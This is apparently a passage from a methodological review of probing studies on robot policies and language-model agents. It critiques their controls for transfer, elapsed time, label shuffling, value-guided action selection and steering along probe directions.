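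The best layer for new tasks suggests the same thing. For both Pi0.5 and OpenVLA, it was the vision encoder, which processes only the image. In LIBERO-Goal, the image does not determine the task. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, gave policies the instruction for a different task in the same scene, and found that all of Pi0.5's success on LIBERO-Goal depended on having the right instruction. So the probes that transferred best to new tasks had no information about what the robot was supposed to do.

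This can work if failed attempts look wrong regardless of the goal. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in VLA policies, describes such failures on another set of LIBERO tasks. One policy's arm moved into odd positions outside the camera's view, and OpenVLA's arm often froze or shook partway through. An image encoder can distinguish a frozen arm from a working one without estimating the chance of success.

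Robot training does change what a probe can find when the target is visual detail relevant to the robot's actions. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that a probe for such detail had an $R^2$ of 0.81 on a DINOv2 encoder that had been through robot training and 0.24 on the original encoder. The contrast suggests that success on LIBERO-Goal depends mostly on coarse, visible facts about the scene, which general image encoders already capture. Other papers use these general features to track task progress. *ProgressVLA* (2026) describes a progress estimator built on frozen DINOv2 and CLIP features, and *Cleanly-DINO* (2026) reports that raw DINOv2 features track progress on a small hand-labelled dataset.

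Pi0, an earlier relative of Pi0.5, is the exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network specialised for producing actions loses information about outcomes. But Pi0's best layer on new tasks was also in its vision encoder, the part furthest from the actions, and even that layer scored far below a random projection. In *SAFE*, a small nonlinear detector on Pi0's final layer reached an AUROC of 0.73 on LIBERO tasks outside its training set. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but Pi0 evidently keeps some information about success. A fault in extracting the features could explain the low score just as well as specialisation could.

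### New tasks on other benchmarks

Outside LIBERO-Goal, the probes largely failed on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two other simulated benchmarks, CALVIN-D and RobotWin.

| Benchmark and network | $R^2$, split by demonstration | $R^2$, split by task | Rank correlation, split by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN-D, OpenVLA | 0.301 | 0.039 | 0.34 |
| RobotWin, Pi0.5 vision encoder | 0.872 | −0.853 | 0.11 |

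An $R^2$ of −0.853 means that the probe's squared error was 1.85 times that of always predicting the average. A probe with such a score can still be useful if it ranks states correctly but gets the overall level wrong for an unfamiliar task. The rank correlation helps to check this because it ignores the level. It was 0.34 on CALVIN-D, where the ordering was partly preserved, but only 0.11 on RobotWin, where the ordering was mostly lost too.

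RobotWin therefore has both the best result on familiar tasks and the worst on new ones. This would not happen if a single direction in the hidden state represented "likely to succeed" in every task. The probe must have relied mainly on features that accompany success in particular tasks, such as how one object looks in its final position. Transfer is easier in LIBERO-Goal because its tasks share objects, and four of the ten involve putting the same bowl somewhere.

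Zhang and colleagues accept that these results don't support robust transfer between tasks. In simulation, the simpler of the two detectors in *SAFE* had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.85 on new tasks, but on a real robot its AUROC fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones.

The 0.55 on LIBERO-Goal is therefore not evidence of a general value signal, though the model could still have a separate signal for each task.

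### Why the progress baseline is not a clock

Zhang and colleagues argue from the low scores for progress and task identity that the probe must detect more than a stopwatch or a task label would reveal. The argument works for task identity. Its $R^2$ of −0.001 in the split by demonstration shows that the average label hardly differs between tasks. (The score in the split by task is uninformative, because the probe has no training data for a new task's label.)

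It doesn't work for time. Progress is $t/T$, the share of the attempt that has passed, and Zhang and colleagues' other time baseline, time-to-go, is $1 - t/T$, so a linear probe gets exactly the same predictions from either. Both divide by the attempt's final length, so neither shows how long the attempt has run, which is the most useful information a clock could give. A LIBERO attempt stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one runs to the time limit. *SAFE* points out that a detector that only counted steps would perfectly separate successes from failures on complete attempts, so *SAFE* compares LIBERO attempts of the same task at equal length.

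A made-up dataset shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the attempts succeed after 150 steps and the rest fail after 300, which gives roughly the same average length as the real recordings. A linear probe on $t/T$ would have an $R^2$ of about 0.07. Predicting the average label for each elapsed step would give about 0.30 without any information about the scene. A hidden state might reflect elapsed time indirectly, for example through the arm's position, and the baselines in the table could not detect this.

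### Pairs from the same task and timestep

Zhang and colleagues controlled for elapsed time directly by matching frames on task and timestep. Among frames from the same task and timestep, they paired those whose labels differed by at least 0.20 and measured the probe's pairwise accuracy.

The main Pi0.5 probe ranked 94.22% of 4,605 pairs correctly. It was the most accurate of ten probes, trained on two layers with five random seeds per layer, which ranged from 89.58% to 94.22%. Their average of 92.16% is the better figure to quote.

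This is strong evidence against the two named shortcuts, but all 4,605 pairs come from just three tasks: opening the middle drawer, pushing the plate and placing the bottle on the rack. Many pairs must also draw on the same attempts, so the pairs are not independent, and an uncertainty interval would have to come from resampling whole attempts.

It's also unclear whether the pairs came from held-out attempts. Zhang and colleagues describe applying a trained probe to a table of features, but don't say whether the table excluded the attempts used for training. A linear probe on a hidden state with thousands of dimensions can easily memorise 1,400 attempts. Memorisation probably doesn't fully explain the 92% accuracy, because the $R^2$ of 0.74 on new attempts at familiar tasks is too high. But accuracy on new pairs could well be lower.

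The biggest gap is that Zhang and colleagues report matched results only for Pi0.5. They had already computed features for CLIP, DINOv2 and the random projection on the same frames, so testing those probes on the same pairs would have taken little extra work. If CLIP also ranked about 92% of the pairs correctly, the signal that remains after matching would be something any good image encoder picks up. If CLIP ranked only 70% correctly, Pi0.5 would have something that CLIP lacks. The matched control shows that the signal isn't task identity or elapsed time, but it doesn't show that the signal has anything to do with Pi0.5 being a robot policy.

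### A shuffle that gives 50% for any probe

Zhang and colleagues set the 94.22% against a control they call a label shuffle, which scored 50.05%. In this control, they left the probe and the pairs as they were and randomly swapped which frame in each pair counted as the better one. If the probe's real accuracy is $a$ and each pair has an even chance of being swapped, the expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

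whatever $a$ is. A probe that relied entirely on a shortcut would score 50%, and so would a probe that had somehow obtained the answers. With 4,605 pairs, chance variation has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The reported figures, including 48.49% to 51.19% for the separate tasks, are what coin flips would produce. The "gap" of 44 points between probe and control is just the probe's accuracy minus 50.

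A shuffle is informative only if the researcher trains a new probe on the shuffled labels, as Hewitt and Liang did with their control tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, provide a good example in a different setting. They took hidden states from a language model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the model answered the same question directly. They labelled each state by whether inserting it led to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe might have predicted the label from position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. In the two models they studied, the retrained probes had average AUROCs of 0.552 and 0.532, compared with 0.836 and 0.796 for the original probes.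 Differences in success rate between positions could therefore explain only a small part of the original scores.

The equivalent for the robot data would be to shuffle labels among frames with the same task and timestep, retrain the probe, and score it against the shuffled labels. Any $R^2$ left on held-out frames would measure how much task and time contribute. Accuracy well above 50% on the matched pairs would show that the pairs overlap with the training data and that the probe can memorise them.

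Shuffling labels frame by frame would make memorisation look harder than it is, since near-identical neighbours would get conflicting labels. Exchanging the labels of whole attempts within a task is better because it preserves how the labels drift over time, much like the session permutation test for neurons. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a control of this type that shuffles entire label sequences across inputs. On one task, the control probes stayed at about 24% accuracy, which is what position alone allows, while the real probes reached 100%.

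Even retraining the probe on shuffled labels can't reveal a shortcut that correlates with the outcome. If every failed attempt had slightly dimmer lighting, shuffling the labels would also break their link with the lighting, and the control would fall to chance. Addressing this problem requires matching successful and failed attempts more closely.

### What still differs within a pair

The most obvious remaining difference is visible progress. At step 100, one robot may have the plate almost in place while another has yet to touch it. The label depends directly on this progress, even when both attempts succeed. It is 0.90 with 10 steps to go and 0.67 with 40 steps to go, a large enough difference to form a pair. When a pair compares two successes, the probe only has to detect which robot is further along. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs are of this kind.

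A state closer to the goal has a higher value, so a probe that detects progress is detecting something relevant to value. But the claim that the hidden state shows how far the plate has moved is much weaker than the claim that the policy represents its chance of success, and the matched pairs can't distinguish between them.

In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed a network trained to predict the results of a robot's actions. In a dataset of only successful attempts, the probe separated early from late moments with an AUROC of 0.87. Since there were no failures to detect, this gives an idea of how easy progress alone is to decode.

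Liu and colleagues also developed a stricter matching method for training. They paired each segment of a successful attempt with a failure of the same task that began to go wrong at about the same time, choosing the failure with the most similar images. They warn that otherwise a network can tell successes from failures by scene layout, progress or style of movement. When they used random failures of the same task instead, the resulting policy's success rate on LIBERO was 2.9 points lower. Such differences evidently affect what a network learns.

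In one experiment in *SAFE*, the detector predicted 40% of failures after a single timestep. The robot had barely moved by then, so the detector can only have used the task and the objects' starting positions. Matching for task and time doesn't control for those positions or for how the recordings were made. If the successes were mostly human demonstrations and the failures mostly a robot's own attempts, a probe could rank the pairs by style of movement.

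Reporting accuracy by timestep would improve the matched test, since high accuracy in the first few steps would suggest that the probe relies on the layout or the source of the recordings. It would also help to pair frames in which the plate is equally far from its target, one from an attempt that later succeeds and one from an attempt that later fails. A probe that still ranked these correctly would be detecting something closer to the robot's chance of success.

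### Changing the instruction

Whether a state is promising depends on the goal. A half-open drawer is a sign of progress for a robot told to open it, but irrelevant for one told to move the wine bottle. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the probe reflects this by keeping the image, swapping in the instruction from another task, and measuring how the score changed.

The score from the vision encoder didn't change in any of 14,080 comparisons, as expected, since the instruction never reaches that part of the network. Scores from Pi0.5's later layers did change, but in no consistent direction. With one probe on the final layer, the original instruction scored 0.12 higher on average, and it scored higher in 54% of comparisons. With another probe on the same layer, trained with a different random seed, the original scored 0.08 lower on average. With a probe on an earlier layer, it scored 0.02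 lower on average and scored higher in only 37% of comparisons.

Individual tasks show large and opposite effects that partly cancel in the averages. In the run with the positive average, images from the top drawer task scored 1.40 lower with their own instruction than with a substitute, while images from the wine rack task scored 1.24 higher. The label ranges only from 0 to 1, so changing the instruction can move the score by more than the label's full range.

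Differences in task difficulty don't explain the pattern of score changes after a swap. A genuine value estimate could rise if the new task were easier, but Pi0.5 succeeds in 82% of attempts at the top drawer task and only 36% at the wine rack task, so the drawer's own instruction should score higher than the rack's. A simpler explanation is that each instruction shifts the score by a roughly fixed amount, whatever the image shows. The shifts for different tasks would then mostly cancel, which would explain the averages near zero.

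Zhang and colleagues conclude only that the instruction affects the features the probe uses, and that the probe is not a calibrated reward model. They add that the unstable sign doesn't undermine the matched pairs, because both frames in a pair have the same instruction and any fixed shift cancels out. They are right, but for the same reason a probe could do well on matched pairs without using the goal at all. Pi0.5 itself must use the goal, since Li and colleagues showed that its success on these tasks depends completely on the instruction.

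## Robot policies: using the probe to choose actions

The matched pairs compared moments from different recorded attempts, but a robot in the middle of a task must choose among the few movements its policy might make from its current state. To test whether the probe helps with this choice, Zhang and colleagues used it to score Pi0.5's candidate movements in a simulator. Pi0.5 succeeded more often on two of the three difficult tasks they tried. But the program that chose the movements also had access to simulated success, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the probe.

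### How the selector works

Pi0.5 produces its actions in chunks, short sequences of movements that it plans in one go. Its output is partly random, so the same image and instruction can lead to different chunks. At each decision, the selector goes through five steps:

1. It samples 16 chunks from Pi0.5 and keeps the first five actions of each.
2. It saves the state of the simulator and tries each five-action prefix from there. For prefix $k$ it records whether the task was completed, the reward $r_k$, and the probe's score $s_k$ for the resulting state.
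3. If any prefixes completed the task, it picks the one with the highest probe score.
4. If none did, it picks the prefix with the highest $z(r_k) + z(s_k)$, where $z$ puts rewards and scores on a common scale within the 16 candidates.
5. It restores the saved state and executes the five chosen actions.

The cycle repeats until the task succeeds or the attempt reaches 300 steps. A full-length attempt therefore involves 60 decisions and 4,800 simulated steps.

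Zhang and colleagues compared this with greedy decoding, which executes Pi0.5's default chunk, and with random choice, which samples 16 chunks, picks one at random and executes its first five actions.

### Successes on three tasks

| Task | Attempts per method | Greedy | Random choice | Value-guided choice | p, value-guided against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 450 | 140 (31.1%) | 166 (36.9%) | 191 (42.4%) | 0.0614 |
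| Push plate | 300 | 80 (26.7%) | 101 (33.7%) | 133 (44.3%) | 0.003 |
| Wine rack | 300 | 107 (35.7%) | 108 (36.0%) | 132 (44.0%) | 0.026 |
| Middle drawer | 150 | 58 (38.7%) | 56 (37.3%) | 59 (39.3%) | – |

Zhang and colleagues call the three-task result borderline and the drawer a case of no gain. (In an earlier pilot of 50 attempts, the drawer had shown a 16-point gain over random choice.)

The most striking result is the rise on the plate task from 26.7% to 44.3%, but random choice alone produced 7.0 of those 17.7 points. Choosing at random from 16 samples is equivalent to drawing one sample, so the random control is Pi0.5 with some randomness and a new decision every five actions. Either change could help a policy that tends to get stuck. The selector accounts for at most the remaining 10.7 points.

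Even that split is unstable. The 300 attempts at the plate and the rack appear to combine 150 from the three-task run with 150 from a follow-up. If so, subtraction gives the results of each batch for the two tasks together:

| Batch (plate and rack, 300 attempts per method) | Greedy | Random choice | Value-guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-task run | 82 | 110 | 132 |
| Follow-up | 105 | 99 | 133 |

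Value-guided choice did equally well in both batches. Random choice clearly beat greedy decoding in one batch and did slightly worse in the other. The advantage of value-guided choice over random choice is therefore the more dependable of the two gains and the one that needs explaining.

### The missing arm without a probe

The value-guided arm differs from the random arm in more than the probe. It tries every candidate in the simulator and takes any that completes the task. Suppose that the plate is so close to its target that each sampled prefix has a 5% chance of finishing the job. Random choice then succeeds at that decision 5% of the time. A selector that checks all 16 prefixes finds a successful one with probability

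$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

and needs no probe to do so. This check can matter only within five actions of success, and many attempts that get that close would succeed anyway. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it determined the choice, so its share of the 10.7 points could be small or large.

The reward is probably less of a problem. LIBERO gives a reward of 1 on success and 0 at every other step, according to *RL with LIBERO Benchmarks*, documentation for the reinforcement learning library RLinf. If Zhang and colleagues used that reward, all candidates receive the same reward whenever none has succeeded, so only the probe determines the choice in step 4.

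The experiment therefore needs another arm that has the same simulator access, including the reward, but no probe. This arm would choose a successful prefix if there were one, choose by reward otherwise, and break ties at random. Only the difference between this arm and the full selector could be attributed to the probe. A further arm could use a probe on CLIP or DINOv2 features. The matched-pair test also lacked this comparison.

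Searching in a simulator can improve a robot policy's success rate even without a learned value. Neary, Younis and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search*, built a planner that searches a tree of possible action sequences in the LIBERO simulator. The policy's own preferences guide the search, which stops when a simulated attempt succeeds. The planner raised success rates by up to 67 percentage points without estimating value.

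In *V-VLAPS*, Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) later trained a small nonlinear network on the hidden states of Octo, another robot policy, to predict discounted success, and used the network's predictions to guide the same search.

| Method | Average success, 600 s of search per attempt | Average success, 1,800 s of search per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Octo with search, no learned value | 87.4% | 88.4% |
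| Octo with search and learned value | 87.4% | 91.6% |

Octo alone succeeded 60.2% of the time. With the longer search, 28 of the 31 percentage points gained over Octo came without any learned value. This planner looks much further ahead than five actions, so the proportion doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues' selector, but it does show that the missing arm could perform well. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison lacks a control with shuffled training targets or an untrained network. Such a control matters because any extra term in the planner's scoring rule, even noise, changes which branches it explores.

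### Doing without the simulator

The simulation takes a lot of computing time. An attempt at the plate task took 22 seconds on average with greedy decoding and 482 seconds with the selector. Random choice took 230 seconds, although it needed only one of the 16 samples it generated. Compared with random choice, each additional success took about 39 minutes of computing on the plate, 47 on the rack and 185 on the drawer. A robot outside a simulator also can't try 16 movements and return everything to its starting state after each one.

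Zhang and colleagues tried to train a scorer to reproduce the selector's preferences without the computation that simulation requires. On the top drawer, it raised success from 35 of 50 attempts with random choice to 43 of 50. On the middle drawer, success fell from 25 to 23. On RobotWin, the scorer ranked 52% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. Even a successful scorer would not show how much the probe contributed, because the preferences it learns already incorporate success in simulation.

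Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, had more success with a different design. They took hidden states from the part of the policy that generates actions, where each candidate chunk has its own hidden state before the robot moves. They then trained a small nonlinear network to tell the hidden states of successful attempts from those of failed ones. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, they compared several ways of choosing among 16 candidates:

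| How the robot chooses | Pi0 | Pi0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a single sample | 32.2% | 43.1% |
| Picks one of 16 samples at random | 33.0% | 44.1% |
| Scores the camera image and raw actions | 32.4% | 50.2% |
| Scores the policy's hidden states | 38.1% | 54.7% |

No method in this table tries candidate actions in a simulator, so the gains over random choice come from the scorers. Scorers that use hidden states do about five points better than those that use images and raw actions, which is direct evidence that the policy's internal activity helps in choosing actions. The Pi0.5 figures may be somewhat inflated because Park and colleagues tuned their scorer on that policy and benchmark. They used the same settings for Pi0.

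The Pi0 result also counts against Zhang and colleagues' explanation for Pi0's low offline score, because Park and colleagues found useful information about outcomes in exactly the part of Pi0 that produces actions.

### Why 92% on matched pairs may not help

The matched-pair test included only pairs whose labels differed by at least 0.20. Five actions rarely make that much difference. Suppose 70 steps remain, and one five-action prefix makes normal progress while another makes none but does no harm. The resulting states have labels of $0.99^{65} \approx 0.520$ and $0.99^{70} \approx 0.495$, a gap of 0.025.

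A probe can be accurate on large gaps and nearly useless on small ones. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of ranking two states correctly when their true values differ by $\Delta$ is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take $\sigma = 0.15$. With a gap of 0.30, the probe ranks the pair correctly about 92% of the time, which happens to match the average in the matched-pair test. With a gap of 0.02, the same probe is right about 54% of the time.

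The selector also has to pick from 16 candidates rather than two. If one candidate is better than 15 equal ones by 0.30, the probe scores it highest about 59% of the time. If it is better by 0.02, the probe scores it highest about 8% of the time, while a random choice would pick it 6% of the time.

This example uses a made-up error size and pessimistically assumes that the errors are independent. Candidates from one state share an instruction and most of the scene, so part of the probe's error is likely to be the same for all of them and cancel out when they are compared. Small advantages may also add up over 60 decisions. The example therefore shows only that a probe can do well on matched pairs and still add little when used to choose actions.

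Real scores can be very close together. In failed searches on three hard tasks, where the planner ran out of time before making a move, Ren and colleagues' network gave the candidates values between −0.01 and 0.02, because every option was still very far from success.

Sampling more candidates doesn't necessarily help, because it raises the chance of choosing one that the score overrates. *RoboMonkey* (2025) reports that V-GPS, a learned value function, chose worse actions, measured by distance from a recorded reference action, once it had more than eight samples. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of candidates to 32, value-guided choice beat random choice by 14 points on the plate task and trailed it by 2 on the rack task. With 50 attempts per task, neither figure is precise enough to show a trend.

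### When there is nothing better to choose

Even a perfect score gains nothing if all the candidates lead to the same outcome. Park and colleagues measure what is at stake in a state $s$ as the gap between the best of $K$ candidates and the average one:

$$C(s) = \max_k Q(s, a_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(s, a_k)$$

To estimate $Q$, they tried each candidate in a simulator and let the policy finish the task. Across 500 states, $C$ was moderately correlated (0.49) with how much the candidates' hidden states differed from one another. The candidates varied little during routine movements, such as carrying an object through open space, and more just before a grasp. Training the scorer to give more weight to moments like those before a grasp accounted for 4.1 points of its result with Pi0.5.

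In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how often the choice between candidate actions could affect a robot's success. They used Cosmos Policy, a robot policy that also predicts future images and expected return. At each of 48 decision points across four tasks, they simulated 16 candidate actions to the end. At 42 of these points, either all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed, so the choice could affect success at only the other six.

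| How the candidate is chosen | Success at 48 early decisions | Success at 64 decisions throughout the task |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| By the policy's own value estimate | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| With knowledge of the outcomes | 79.2% | 59.4% |

The perfect selector gained about ten points at the early decisions, while the value estimate gained none. In the six cases that mattered, the estimate never picked a successful candidate, though random choice would have picked only about one. Cosmos Policy's developers had trained the estimate to predict return, so an explicit value signal can also fail at this task. Yuan and colleagues also tried subsets of candidates whose actions differed more, but the perfect selector did no better with these than with the first few samples.

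These findings suggest two possible explanations for why Zhang and colleagues' selector gained almost nothing on the middle drawer. Pi0.5 may rarely have proposed a better movement, or it may have done so and the probe failed to identify it. Simulating all the candidates to the end would distinguish between these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do this.

Pi0.5 put the bowl on the stove in 49 of 50 attempts and on the cabinet in all 50, which left almost no room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded both tasks and kept those where greedy decoding succeeded at most about 40% of the time. That is reasonable for testing whether a score can help, but the gains on the plate and the rack don't show how much the selector would help across all ten tasks.

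### The policy never sees the scores

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Pi0.5 contains a signal about success that it doesn't fully use when it generates actions. The selector results wouldn't establish this even if the missing arm had been run and had shown that the probe accounted for all 10.7 points. The simulator supplies the consequences of each action, and the probe only evaluates them, by scoring hidden states that Pi0.5 computes from images taken after each simulated prefix. In normal operation, those images don't exist yet when Pi0.5 chooses an action, so it isn't failing to use information it has.

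To show that the current hidden state already contains the relevant information, a researcher would have to predict the result of each candidate before executing it. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, define probing for robots in this way. In their definition, the readout direction depends on the proposed actions $\mathbf{u}$:

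$$\psi(F_{\mathbf{u}}(x)) = \lambda(x) \cdot \gamma_\psi(\mathbf{u})$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the hidden state in the present situation $x$, $F_{\mathbf{u}}(x)$ is the situation after the actions, and $\psi$ is the quantity of interest, which could be value. Park and colleagues' scorer comes closer to this than Zhang and colleagues' probe, because it uses hidden states that the policy computes before it acts.

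Neither scorer tests whether Pi0.5 uses the signal, because Pi0.5 would generate the same 16 chunks from a given state without a selector. A person who watched the simulations and picked the best one could also improve the results, and this would reveal nothing about Pi0.5's internal computation. The failure on the middle drawer doesn't rule out that Pi0.5 uses information about its chance of success there.

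Jeong and colleagues treat steering as a separate problem because a readout doesn't determine how changing the hidden state will alter the policy's actions. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied how three VLA policies handle recent images. They combined linear probes with interchange interventions, which copy hidden states from one run of a network into another. They report a dissociation between what the policies encode about those images and how they use it. Zhang and colleagues made no comparable intervention on the success signal.

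## Language-model agents that encode the better action and take the worse one

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, intervened on a value signal in language-model agents. In these agents, a language model receives a description of its situation, writes an action and gets back the result. At many decisions, a linear probe on the model's hidden state picked out the better action while the model took a worse one, which Luo and colleagues call value-policy dissociation. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's readout direction had little effect on the model's choices, but a direction fitted by a different method changed them more reliably.

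The probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the model had worked out which action was better. The steering result is easier to explain, and the explanation applies to any linear probe.

### Value in a grid and in a shop

The three models were Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, which belong to one family, and GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out some reasoning before it answers. In the first environment, Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 board with some blocked cells. It discovers blocked cells only when it stands next to them. The prompt lists every cell seen so far, so the model doesn't have to remember them. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 13% of runs, Qwen2.5-32B in 58% and GPT-OSS-20B in 55%. In many runs, the agent got stuck stepping back and forth between two cells.

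Luo and colleagues define the value of a move by the number of steps that remain after it:

$$V(s,a) = -d_{M(s)}(s_a, g)$$

Here $s_a$ is the cell the move leads to, $g$ is the goal, and $d_{M(s)}$ is the length of the shortest path on the map known so far, with unseen cells treated as free. In one recorded run, the goal was three cells above the agent, and the agent had just found that the cell directly above it was blocked. Moving left or right would leave 4 steps and moving down would leave 6, so the values are −4, −4 and −6.

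This is the value for an agent that plans perfectly on the known map, and these models don't plan perfectly. It also has only two levels at any decision, because the agent can always step back, so each legal move makes the remaining path either one step shorter or one step longer. Ranking the moves therefore only requires identifying the ones that shorten the path. A network that stored only which moves are good would produce the same ranking, much as simulated policy neurons were misidentified as action-value neurons in the striatum analysis.

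The second environment, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The agent gets an instruction, such as to find a dual-band media player for under 340 dollars, and has 15 steps to search, click and buy. The reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how well the purchase matches the instruction. To estimate the value of clicking a product, Luo and colleagues had the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the rewards:

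$$\widehat{Q}^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{c=1}^{40} R^{(c)}(s,a)$$

This average is a noisy estimate of a true action value under the model's own policy. If the reward has a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.09. When one product is really better by 0.05, the averages would put the two in the wrong order almost 30% of the time. Luo and colleagues kept every pair whose averages differed, however slightly.

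The probes use hidden states from before the model writes anything. In Grid, the probe uses the state at the last token of the prompt to predict the values of all four moves. In WebShop, it uses the states at two product codes in the list of allowed clicks to predict which product has the higher value.

### Straight-line distance and word overlap

Each environment has an obvious shortcut. In Grid it is the Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between a cell and the goal, ignoring obstacles. This often gives the right answer but fails when the agent has to go around an obstacle. In the recorded run, moving up into the blocked cell ranks best by this measure, and the other three moves tie because they all lead to cells at a Manhattan distance of 4.

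To check whether the hidden states contain more than this, Luo and colleagues trained another linear probe to predict the remaining distance from all 25 cells at once. On detour cells, where known obstacles make the shortest path longer than the Manhattan distance, the probe's error was far smaller than the baseline's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the baseline, which is by definition wrong on these cells, and always by at least two steps. Still, a probe that relied only on the positions of the agent and the goal would make similar errors, so this probe's predictions must reflect the obstacles too.

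A stricter matched control would compare moves with equal Manhattan distances but different path lengths, such as left and down in the recorded run. Luo and colleagues don't report one, but their readout finds the best move in 98% or more of Grid states, so it can't be failing in many of the states that require a detour.

In WebShop, the shortcut is word overlap between the product and the instruction. Luo and colleagues measured this overlap with TF-IDF, a score that gives more weight to rare words, and describe it as already a strong baseline. The probe ranks about 80% of pairs correctly, but they did not match pairs for word overlap, so some of that accuracy probably comes from the overlap. Position in the results list could be another shortcut if the shop's search engine puts the closest matches first.

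### A map already in the prompt

The Grid prompt gives the agent's position, the goal and the known obstacles, which is all the information needed to calculate the values. Another linear probe recovered the complete 25-cell map from the hidden state in 72% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. So the value probe might be calculating the values itself, using a map that the model has only copied from the prompt.

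A linear probe can't do much planning itself, because path length is not a weighted sum of blocked cells. Whether one obstacle forces a detour depends on where the others are. Some of the necessary nonlinear computation must therefore happen before the probed layer, but it doesn't have to be planning. Any large network turns its input into thousands of nonlinear features, and on a 5 by 5 board a linear probe may be able to assemble path lengths from features that aren't used for planning. Even a random projection did fairly well in the robot study. Luo and colleagues report no probe on an untrained network or on the written map itself, and without these baselines we can't attribute the value probe's accuracy to anything the models learned about planning.

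Results from larger grids suggest that the small grid helps the probe. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on fully visible grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. A linear probe for the distance to the goal had an $R^2$ of only 0.42 before the model reasoned and 0.47 afterwards, with an average error of just over 3 steps. The prompts also differed, as Arghal and colleagues drew the grid in text while Luo and colleagues listed its cells. Even so, path length evidently can't be decoded almost perfectly from this model in every setting.

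### When the readout is right and the model is wrong

Luo and colleagues compared the readout's top choice with the model's choice on the same decisions. The accuracies in the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Environment and model | Readout right, model wrong | Readout wrong, model right | Readout accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 97.9% | 41.4% |
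| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 62.3% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | 84.3% | 48.7% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% | 82.3% | 55.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% | 80.2% | 49.9% |

Luo and colleagues emphasise how lopsided the disagreements are. But the difference between the two kinds of disagreement always equals the difference between the two accuracies:

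$$P(\text{readout right, model wrong}) - P(\text{readout wrong, model right}) = A_{\text{readout}} - A_{\text{model}}$$

The lopsided table therefore shows only that the readout is more accurate than the model. An ordinary route planner with no access to the model would produce an even more lopsided table, because it would be right in every Grid state, including the 36% to 59% in which the model chose badly. The probe has a similar advantage, because Luo and colleagues trained it on correct values from 1,200 maps, while the models had only their instructions.

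In WebShop, the readout's errors are nearly independent of Qwen2.5-32B's. If they were fully independent, the readout would be right and the model wrong in 0.802 × 0.501 = 40.2% of cases, and the observed figure is 39.8%. The model's accuracy is about 50% partly because Luo and colleagues kept only decisions where repeated sampling had led the model to click on different products.

The table rules out the explanation that the errors occurred because the hidden state lacked the information needed to choose well. Luo and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model had evaluated the actions and then failed to act on its evaluation. That claim also requires evidence that the model itself computes these values, and an intervention could provide some.

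### Why pushing along a readout can do nothing

The natural intervention is to add the probe's weight vector to the hidden state. This can fail even when the probe is perfect and the model's choice depends on value. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates,

$$h = (v + n,\; n)$$

where $v$ is the value and $n$ is some unrelated quantity. A probe with weights $w = (1,-1)$ recovers the value exactly, because $w \cdot h = (v+n) - n = v$. The second coordinate contains no information about value, and the probe gives it a large weight only to cancel the noise in the first.

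Now suppose that the model's choice depends on the sum of the coordinates, $v + 2n$. Two ways of pushing the hidden state have different effects:

| Added to $h$ | New $h$ | Change in readout | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha(1,-1)$, the readout direction | $(v+n+\alpha,\; n-\alpha)$ | $+2\alpha$ | 0 |
| $\alpha(1,0)$, the value-related change | $(v+n+\alpha,\; n)$ | $+\alpha$ | $+\alpha$ |

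The first push raises the decoded value the most and leaves the choice unchanged. The second changes $h$ in the same way as when the value itself rises by $\alpha$ and nothing else changes.

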